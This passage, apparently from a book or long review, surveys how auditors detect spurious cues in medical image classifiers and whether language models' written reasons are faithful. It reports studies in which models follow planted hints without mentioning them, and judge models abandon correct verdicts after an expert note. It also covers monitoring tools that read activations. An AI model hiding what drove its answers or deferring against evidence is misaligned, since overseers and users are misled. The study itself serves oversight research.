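An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular cue can hide the clinically relevant region and see how well a model still performs. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mask of Truth* with 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, the source of the negative Valencia images, labeled for five conditions. They hid the lungs in some versions of the images and everything except the lungs in others, and trained separate models on each version. The mask followed either the outline of the lungs or a rectangle around them, which hides much more of the chest.

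Models trained on X-rays with the rectangle around the lungs hidden still did well. Their lowest AUC for any condition was 0.74, for pneumonia. A simple formula based on the patient's birth year, sex and X-ray view reached only 0.60 for pneumonia, so the image outside the rectangle must have contained further information about the label. Models trained on complete X-rays did better when the researchers hid the lungs than when they showed only the lungs.

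A doctor might also find signs of disease outside the lungs, so a radiology resident with five years of experience examined 75 of the images. The X-rays without lungs contained 35 cases of the five conditions, and he found two. One was an enlarged heart, which was still visible. The models were therefore probably not using signs that doctors know, although the study tested only one doctor.

The researchers also trained models to detect glaucoma in 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors diagnose this disease from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

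| Visible part of the photograph | AUC |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.68 |
| Only the disc | 0.78 |
| Only a rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except the rectangle | 0.44 |

Hiding the disc lowered performance to nearly chance level or below, but this test could not reveal whether a model relied on a spurious feature of the disc itself, such as its size. Doctors look at the proportions of structures inside the disc, and its size alone does not indicate glaucoma. When Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the visible area in the photographs with glaucoma and left the healthy ones unchanged, the AUC of the model trained on discs rose to 1.0. That model had evidently learned to treat a larger disc as a sign of disease.

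Good performance without the relevant region does not show which cue a classifier uses. Sourget and colleagues looked for the cue with SHAP heat maps. Some maps highlighted a pacemaker in patients with an enlarged heart, which is easy to understand. Others highlighted the edge of the image for no visible reason.

Training a model on X-rays with the lungs masked out can show that the rest of the image contains usable information, but not that a model trained on complete X-rays uses it. Testing a model trained on complete X-rays with masked images is more direct, but the masked area is a black shape unlike anything in the model's training data, and the mask's outline still shows the shape of the lungs. Sourget and colleagues acknowledge that their method estimates the risk of shortcuts and that a firm conclusion needs further analysis.

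Poor results on outside images do not prove that a model relies on the background. In their outside test, models trained only on images of the lungs also did poorly on X-rays from the US hospital in the COVID-19 study, with AUCs between 0.53 and 0.60.

### Adding a disease to a healthy X-ray

Image generators now let auditors change features that they could not cut and paste. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) added one condition at a time to X-rays without any findings and ran four published models on the original and edited versions. Each addition changed the models' predictions for all the other conditions tested, so adding fluid in the lungs, for example, changed the prediction for a hernia. The researchers conclude that the models probably use one disease as a cue for others.

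The test depends on the generator making only the requested changes. Two radiologists checked 800 edited images and found that 93 per cent looked realistic, but for most conditions other than an enlarged heart, 35 to 50 per cent of the images showed an enlarged heart as well. A model that reports an enlarged heart in these images may be right. The added enlarged hearts do not explain the change for hernias, though the generator may also have made changes too subtle for the radiologists to see.

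Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, introduced a generator that can change the direction of the X-ray beam in an image, and report that its images can reveal shortcuts in a classifier. When they checked these edits with separate classifiers, the predictions matched the new direction in 99.6 per cent of images, the patient's original sex in 94.8 per cent, and the original presence or absence of fluid around the lungs in only 72.6 per cent. Some of the mismatches may be errors by the separate classifiers. Still, if a model's diagnosis of fluid changes after such an edit, an auditor cannot be sure whether the model relied on the beam's direction or the edit altered the fluid.

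### The auditor and the clinician at the bedside

Expertise alone probably does not explain why the auditors succeeded, since the clinicians who followed Jabbour and colleagues' biased model also had medical training. The two groups worked under very different conditions.

| | Auditors | Clinician at the bedside |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About 90 seconds to compare two versions of one image, after weeks of computing | Often a few seconds for the explanation, while also making a diagnosis |
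| Cases | Hundreds of image pairs, or thousands of X-rays | One patient at a time |
| Outside data | Labelled images from other hospitals | Usually only the hospital's own patients |
| Access to the model | Can edit an image and run the model again | Sees a score and perhaps a heat map |
| Task | Find out what the model uses | Treat the patient |

Nobody has tested which of these differences matters most, for example by letting clinicians edit an X-ray and see the new score. People probably need to rerun the model to confirm that it relies on a cue, because a clinician who suspects a side marker cannot otherwise check whether it affected the score.

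Auditors can't always get access to a model's network. The developers of several other skin classifiers declined to share their models with DeGrave and colleagues, who obtained the networks in the two phone apps by unpacking the apps' installation files. They needed the networks because their generators learn from how the score responds to small changes in each pixel. Swapping a marker or testing outside images requires only submitting images and reading the scores, so a hospital could run those tests on a product it has bought even if the manufacturer keeps the network secret.

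However, using an explanation method is not enough. DeGrave and colleagues point out that the developers of several COVID-19 classifiers had applied such methods to their own models and still missed severe faults.

It is also unclear how often auditors report nonexistent faults. None of these audits included a model known to be sound, so they provide no false-alarm rate. Researchers could easily measure one with the dermatologists' blinded comparison if they planted a cue in the training data of some classifiers but not others, and counted how often the dermatologists named that cue for each group.

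## Language models that explain their own answers

A language model can give its reasons in ordinary sentences, which can be easier to judge than a heat map but may not report what influenced its answer. The clinicians who saw a heat map over the bones of the chest had to work out that a model can infer age from them. If the model had written "I suspect pneumonia because this patient is over 80", any of them could have judged that reason at once. But a written reason is also output from the model, which may write fluently about the right medical concepts even when something else influenced its answer.

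Omissions are especially hard to catch in written explanations. A faithful heat map of a tagged knee has a bright patch on the tag, which a doctor could find, though she may overlook it. If the model relies on the tag but writes three sensible sentences about the gap between the bones, the text contains no warning sign, so the first of the four steps fails however carefully she reads.

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer. This text becomes part of the model's input, so it can affect the answer. Models can also explain an answer after giving it, but this post hoc explanation can't affect that answer.

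### The planted-hint test

To check whether written reasons are faithful, researchers need to know what influenced the answer. They therefore add an influence themselves:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question with a hint that names a wrong option, such as a remark that an expert chose C.
3. Keep the questions on which the model changed its answer to the hinted option.
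4. Read the reasons it gave for those answers and count how many mention the hint.

The first three steps are an intervention test, like swapping the side markers on an X-ray. The fourth step compares the test result with the model's explanation of its answer.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions, first without a hint and then with one, and changes 200 answers to the hinted option. It mentions the hint when explaining 50 of those 200 answers, or 25 per cent. However, models often vary from one run to the next, so some of these answers would have changed anyway. If another 40 answers changed to one of the two options that were neither the original answer nor the hinted one, chance accounts for about 20 changes per option. The hint then caused about 180 changes, and the model reported it in at most 50 of them, or 28 per cent.

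Researchers also have to decide what counts as a mention. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) uses three labels for a chain of thought: it never refers to the hint, it refers to the hint without relying on it, or it uses the hint as a reason. A chain of thought containing "the user suggests C, but that is wrong" gets the second label. If 20 of the 50 mentions in the example were of this kind, the model would have given the hint as a reason for only 30 of the 180 changes, or 17 per cent.

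### How often models report a hint

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. One hint was a set of example questions whose right answer was always A, and another was a remark by the user suggesting an answer. The hints lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. Of the 426 explanations the researchers read that supported a biased answer, only one mentioned the bias.

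Those models had not been trained to reason at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), the AI developer Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test two models that had. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Both rates are much higher than one in 426, but an overseer who relied on the chain of thought would still have missed most of these hints.

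Small models that explain their answers afterwards do far worse. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, asked models 2,116 multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The table shows how much more often the models chose that option when they saw the sentence, and how often their explanations cited the expert.

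| Model | Rise in choices of the expert's option | Expert cited, when the model followed the hint | Expert cited, when it resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 3.1% | 16.7% |

The explanations had a limit of 48 tokens, or roughly 35 words. Eftekharizadeh searched all of them for mentions of the expert that the automatic count had missed and found only eight, seven of which the limit had cut off just before the word for the expert. Longer explanations might have mentioned the expert more often, because the models could have done so in a second or third sentence.

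Larger and newer models follow such hints too. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, collected 220,000 answers from four models in five languages, without asking for reasons. They counted only questions that a model had first answered correctly. The models switched to a particular wrong option 41.1 per cent of the time when told that "a subject expert" had chosen it, and 12.5 per cent of the time when told that most people had. With the expert hint, the rate ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 66 per cent for Gemma-4-31B, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-32B both at 37 per cent. Some of these switches may be due to chance, because the study did not report how often a meaningless sentence of similar length led to the same wrong option.

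Whether an expert's opinion is a spurious feature is debatable. When the prompt named the right option as the expert's choice, the models answered correctly 85 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent after the meaningless sentence. A person unsure of an answer might also sensibly defer to an expert. Qwen3-32B's behaviour is harder to defend, because it followed a source described as right 20 per cent of the time about as often as one described as right 90 per cent of the time (27 and 26 per cent, respectively). Even when deferring is reasonable, a user who reads an argument about the merits of option C will think the model found independent support for it.

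*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that the faithfulness of a model's stated reasons also depends on how a hint reaches the model. A single percentage for a model is therefore only an average over the hints chosen for testing. Training also matters. *CRoS* (2026) introduces a training method and compares selected examples of reasoning from the resulting model and from a model trained with a rival method. In these examples, both models switched from a correct answer to the hinted wrong one, but only the CRoS model mentioned the hint in its reasoning. The examples do not give a rate, but they show that a model can become more open about a cue while still relying on it, which would help an overseer but not a user who acts on the answer.

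The reasons models give for their answers may become less informative as models improve. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic's interpretability team, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither result measures how often models report the hints they use, so the rates for the newest models could be higher or lower than the 25 and 39 per cent found in 2025. But a model that can reach an answer without writing out its reasoning has more opportunity to use a cue that never appears in the text.

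### Unfaithful reasons without a planted hint

Planted hints are easier to study than real spurious features, because researchers know what the hint is and can remove it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues that looked for contradictions instead of planting hints. A model may answer "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", with a plausible argument each time. At least one answer is wrong, and something other than the quantities probably influenced it, such as a general tendency to say "yes".

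The paper tests explanations by changing the prompt. One model chose the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* and wrote in its chain of thought that the show "was a big hit". An investigator could test that reason by replacing the show with a less famous one and checking whether the choice changed. This works for any reason specific enough to predict what would change the answer. It is less useful when the explanation leaves out an important part of the decision, as the paper found in some cases, because the investigator then has to think of the missing cue herself.

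### Why naming a cue does not prove that the model used it

In the last row of Eftekharizadeh's table, Qwen3-8B cited the expert five times as often when it resisted the hint as when it followed it, presumably because it was explaining why it disagreed. The published rates imply that about 63 per cent of its explanations that cited the expert came from questions on which it had resisted, so an overseer who treated each citation as evidence of reliance would be wrong more often than right. The other two models showed no such pattern, and Eftekharizadeh does not explain the difference.

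If an explanation doesn't mention the expert, the process that wrote it may still have used the hint. The text alone doesn't show whether it did, so Eftekharizadeh looked inside the models.

One experiment copied the network's activations from the run in which the model answered into the run in which it explained its answer. This shifted the explanation by 0.194 on the study's scale. Copying activations from a prompt in which an expert had named a different option shifted it by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect came from inserting activations from another run, whichever option the expert had named. The shift is therefore little evidence that the explanation draws on the original decision.

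In another experiment, Eftekharizadeh searched the activations for a direction that represents the option the expert had named, much as TCAV does for "tag", and found one with an R² of 0.94 to 0.97 on new questions. In one model, editing the activations along this direction changed the explanation more than editing them along a random direction did. Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the labels and fitted a new direction in the same way, so that it could not represent the expert's choice. The new direction still reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. The original result would have looked convincing if it had been compared only with random directions.

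A fourth model passed one version of the test, but the result is ambiguous because the compared edits differed in size. Eftekharizadeh concludes that these experiments leave open whether the explanations draw on the hint. The overseer doesn't need to know this to decide whether to approve a model, because asking the questions with and without the hint already showed that the hint changed about two-thirds of the answers.

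### People who read written reasons

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of people who used AI for tasks such as shopping, medical decisions and quizzes. In one, written explanations made people more likely to rely on the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. They also made the answers seem better and led people to ask fewer follow-up questions. Links to sources and noticeable inconsistencies in the text reduced reliance on wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete. In the dropout predictions described earlier, texts likewise persuaded inexperienced readers almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

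General warnings that a chatbot can make mistakes had little effect in the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed. Telling people where a particular system tends to fail worked better, and made them better at detecting errors in three tasks. This agrees with the loan study, in which people needed to know which colleges admitted only women before they could use the bar chart.

All 18 studies examined whether people relied on the AI, but only six examined whether they checked its answer and two whether they doubted it. The review's list of outcomes does not include whether a reader noticed that an explanation had left out a cue. Few readers probably would, since the omission can't be seen in a single text. A fair experiment would show people the same question with and without the hint, along with the model's reasons in each case, and ask what had changed the answer.

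### Language models as overseers

Models now produce text faster than people can check it, so organisations increasingly ask one language model to review another's work. The reviewing model often receives a record of the steps the first model supposedly took. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how this record affects five models when they act as reviewers.

Each of 19 tasks called for a recommendation that met several requirements, such as a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. The overseer saw the candidates, excerpts from customers' reviews and another assistant's recommendation, and had to accept or reject it. Half of the recommendations broke one requirement, and a review on the screen always showed this. For example, the assistant recommended an expensive restaurant where one reviewer had complained about an "$80 substandard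 meal for two".

The researchers kept the recommendation and the reviews the same and changed only the record of procedure. The record was a template that argued for whatever the assistant had recommended, so it added no evidence. The table gives results for all five models when the reviews had no label naming the restaurant.

| Record of procedure | Wrong recommendations rejected | Right recommendations rejected | Accuracy | Criterion (c) |
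|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 80% | −0.94 |
| Four brief steps | 99% | 50% | 75% | −1.12 |
| A check of each requirement | 100% | 60% | 70% | −1.59 |
| The same, plus a claim to have re-examined one requirement | 100% | 60% | 70% | −1.58 |

The overseer models almost always caught the errors, and in 98 per cent of these cases they named the broken requirement. Longer records did not mislead them, even when those records included a false claim that the assistant had verified that requirement. But with longer records, the overseers lowered their threshold for rejecting a recommendation, and so rejected more of the correct work. Written explanations seem to have the opposite effect on inexperienced people, although nobody has given both groups the same tasks.

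Chen and colleagues also conclude that sensitivity stayed about the same, with a d′ between 2.3 and 2.7. The experiment could hardly have shown a change in error detection, because the hit rate was near 100 per cent from the start. The two highest d′ values also depend on a slight adjustment the researchers had to make, because a hit rate of exactly 100 per cent gives an infinite d′. The rise in false alarms is much firmer evidence than these d′ values.

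The models differed greatly. With the longest record, Qwen3-next-80B rejected 96 per cent of the correct recommendations, up from 58 per cent without a record. The rates for the two Claude Opus models rose only from 22 to 30 per cent and from 26 to 37 per cent. Confidence scores did not help identify the errors of the worst overseer, Qwen3-next-80B, which reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

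In about 60 per cent of the false alarms, the overseer's stated reason was that it could not tell which restaurant a review described. Labelling each review with the restaurant's name eliminated this reason and removed many of the false alarms. Qwen3-next-80B's false-alarm rate with the longest record, for example, fell from 96 to 65 per cent. But in the three models most affected, false alarms still rose with the length of the record. These overseers often rejected a recommendation because no review confirmed one of the requirements.

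Chen and colleagues calculate that if half of the work is faulty, a detailed record is worthwhile only when missing an error does about 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. Assuming that half is faulty favors the detailed record. If only 20 of 1,000 recommendations were faulty and the same rates applied, the record would prevent 0.28 misses and add about 206 false alarms, so a miss would have to do more than 700 times as much harm.

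These overseers were looking for wrong outputs, and they could see the evidence against each one. A model reviewing the knee classifier's reports would see nothing to contradict a correct diagnosis, even if the classifier had based it on a hospital's tag. The near-perfect hit rate therefore gives no reason to expect that model overseers will notice when a correct answer was reached for the wrong reasons.

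### Overseers that follow a hint themselves

A reviewing model could look for its own evidence if it had the tools. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four models tools to inspect another AI agent's work by running its code or querying its database. Each model first judged whether the agent had completed the task. It then judged the same work again after being told, in one added sentence, that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict.

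This test plants a hint for a model that judges an agent's work. In the worst combination of model and task, a note presented as coming from an expert led the judge to reverse 40 per cent of the verdicts it had got right without the note. In one case, the agent had to move 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed both times that all 200 rows had arrived, but with the note it deferred to the expert and failed the agent. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work led the judge to reverse about one correct verdict in ten.

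Brown and colleagues used a panel of three models to compare each overturned verdict with the original run. For the two Claude judges, 67 to 75 per cent of the reversals were what the researchers call over-trust, in which the judge investigated properly, reached the right conclusion in its own words and then adopted the expert's verdict. Unlike Skitka's students, who often failed to look at a gauge that would have corrected them, these judges had already examined the evidence they needed. The smaller models more often stopped investigating too soon or invented evidence.

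The Claude judges were also more likely to give in when they had investigated for longer. The longer investigation may not be the cause, since difficult cases probably take longer and leave more room for doubt. Still, the pattern suggests that telling the judges to check more thoroughly will not solve the problem.

An instruction to ignore earlier reviews worked better. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it reduced the share of correct verdicts that a false note overturned from 18 to 5 per cent, but it also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that a true note corrected from 30 to 12 per cent. If we count a justified change of verdict as a hit and an unjustified one as a false alarm, d′ rises only from about 0.4 to 0.5, while the criterion for following a note rises from 0.7 to 1.4. These values are rough because the two rates come from different tasks, but the instruction seems mainly to have made the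 judge ignore notes in general. An organisation could avoid the problem more simply by withholding earlier verdicts until the judge has recorded its own.

Someone who read the whole record could detect over-trust, because the judge wrote down the correct conclusion before abandoning it. A reader can't find such a contradiction when a model leaves out a hint. But this check requires a person to read the records that the judge was supposed to read for them.

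### Translating internal activity into text

If a model's written reasons leave out a cue, its activations may still contain a sign of it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool from Anthropic that translates activations into sentences. It consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives the activations at one point in a text and writes a description of them. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to reproduce the original activations. Training rewards both for a close match, measured as

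FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the activations)

FVE stands for "fraction of variance explained". It is 0 for a reconstructor that always outputs the average activations and 1 for a perfect copy. The tools in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8, so 20% to 40% of the variance was missing from the reconstruction.

This score rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, even if they contain some false statements. For a text about a historical dynasty, for example, the tool may name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors usually fit the text's general theme, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring points in the text. They therefore look for repeated themes in the descriptions and check any conclusion by other means.

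One of their cases resembles the search for a spurious feature. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken slight and misleading signs in the prompt as evidence that the user's first language was Russian. The word "vodka" in one prompt did not seem to be the cause, because references to Russian appeared in the descriptions before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced it with "champagne". They eventually found faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

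The tool gave researchers an idea of what to look for, and the changed prompt and the training data provided the evidence. Auditors of the COVID-19 classifiers used heat maps in the same way. Unlike heat maps, the descriptions can name an idea, such as "non-native speaker", that has no particular location in the input.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions capture something that affects the output. In one example, a model was about to end a rhyming couplet with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit words in the description with mouse words, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. When the edit was strong enough, the model produced the new rhyme about half of the time. This is causal evidence for that description, but a tool that works half of the time in a chosen example could easily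 miss a cue elsewhere.

The benefit for auditors depends on the test. In one benchmark, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the new tool found the root cause more often than agents without it, even when they had no access to the training data. By contrast, *Would this change your answer?* evaluated explanations of Qwen3-8B's behaviour and found no improvement from interpretability tools, with or without a chain of thought.

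The UK's AI Security Institute notes in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many techniques for monitoring AI are new and their limits are poorly understood. According to Lindsey, the concern that written reasoning will become harder to monitor makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations directly.
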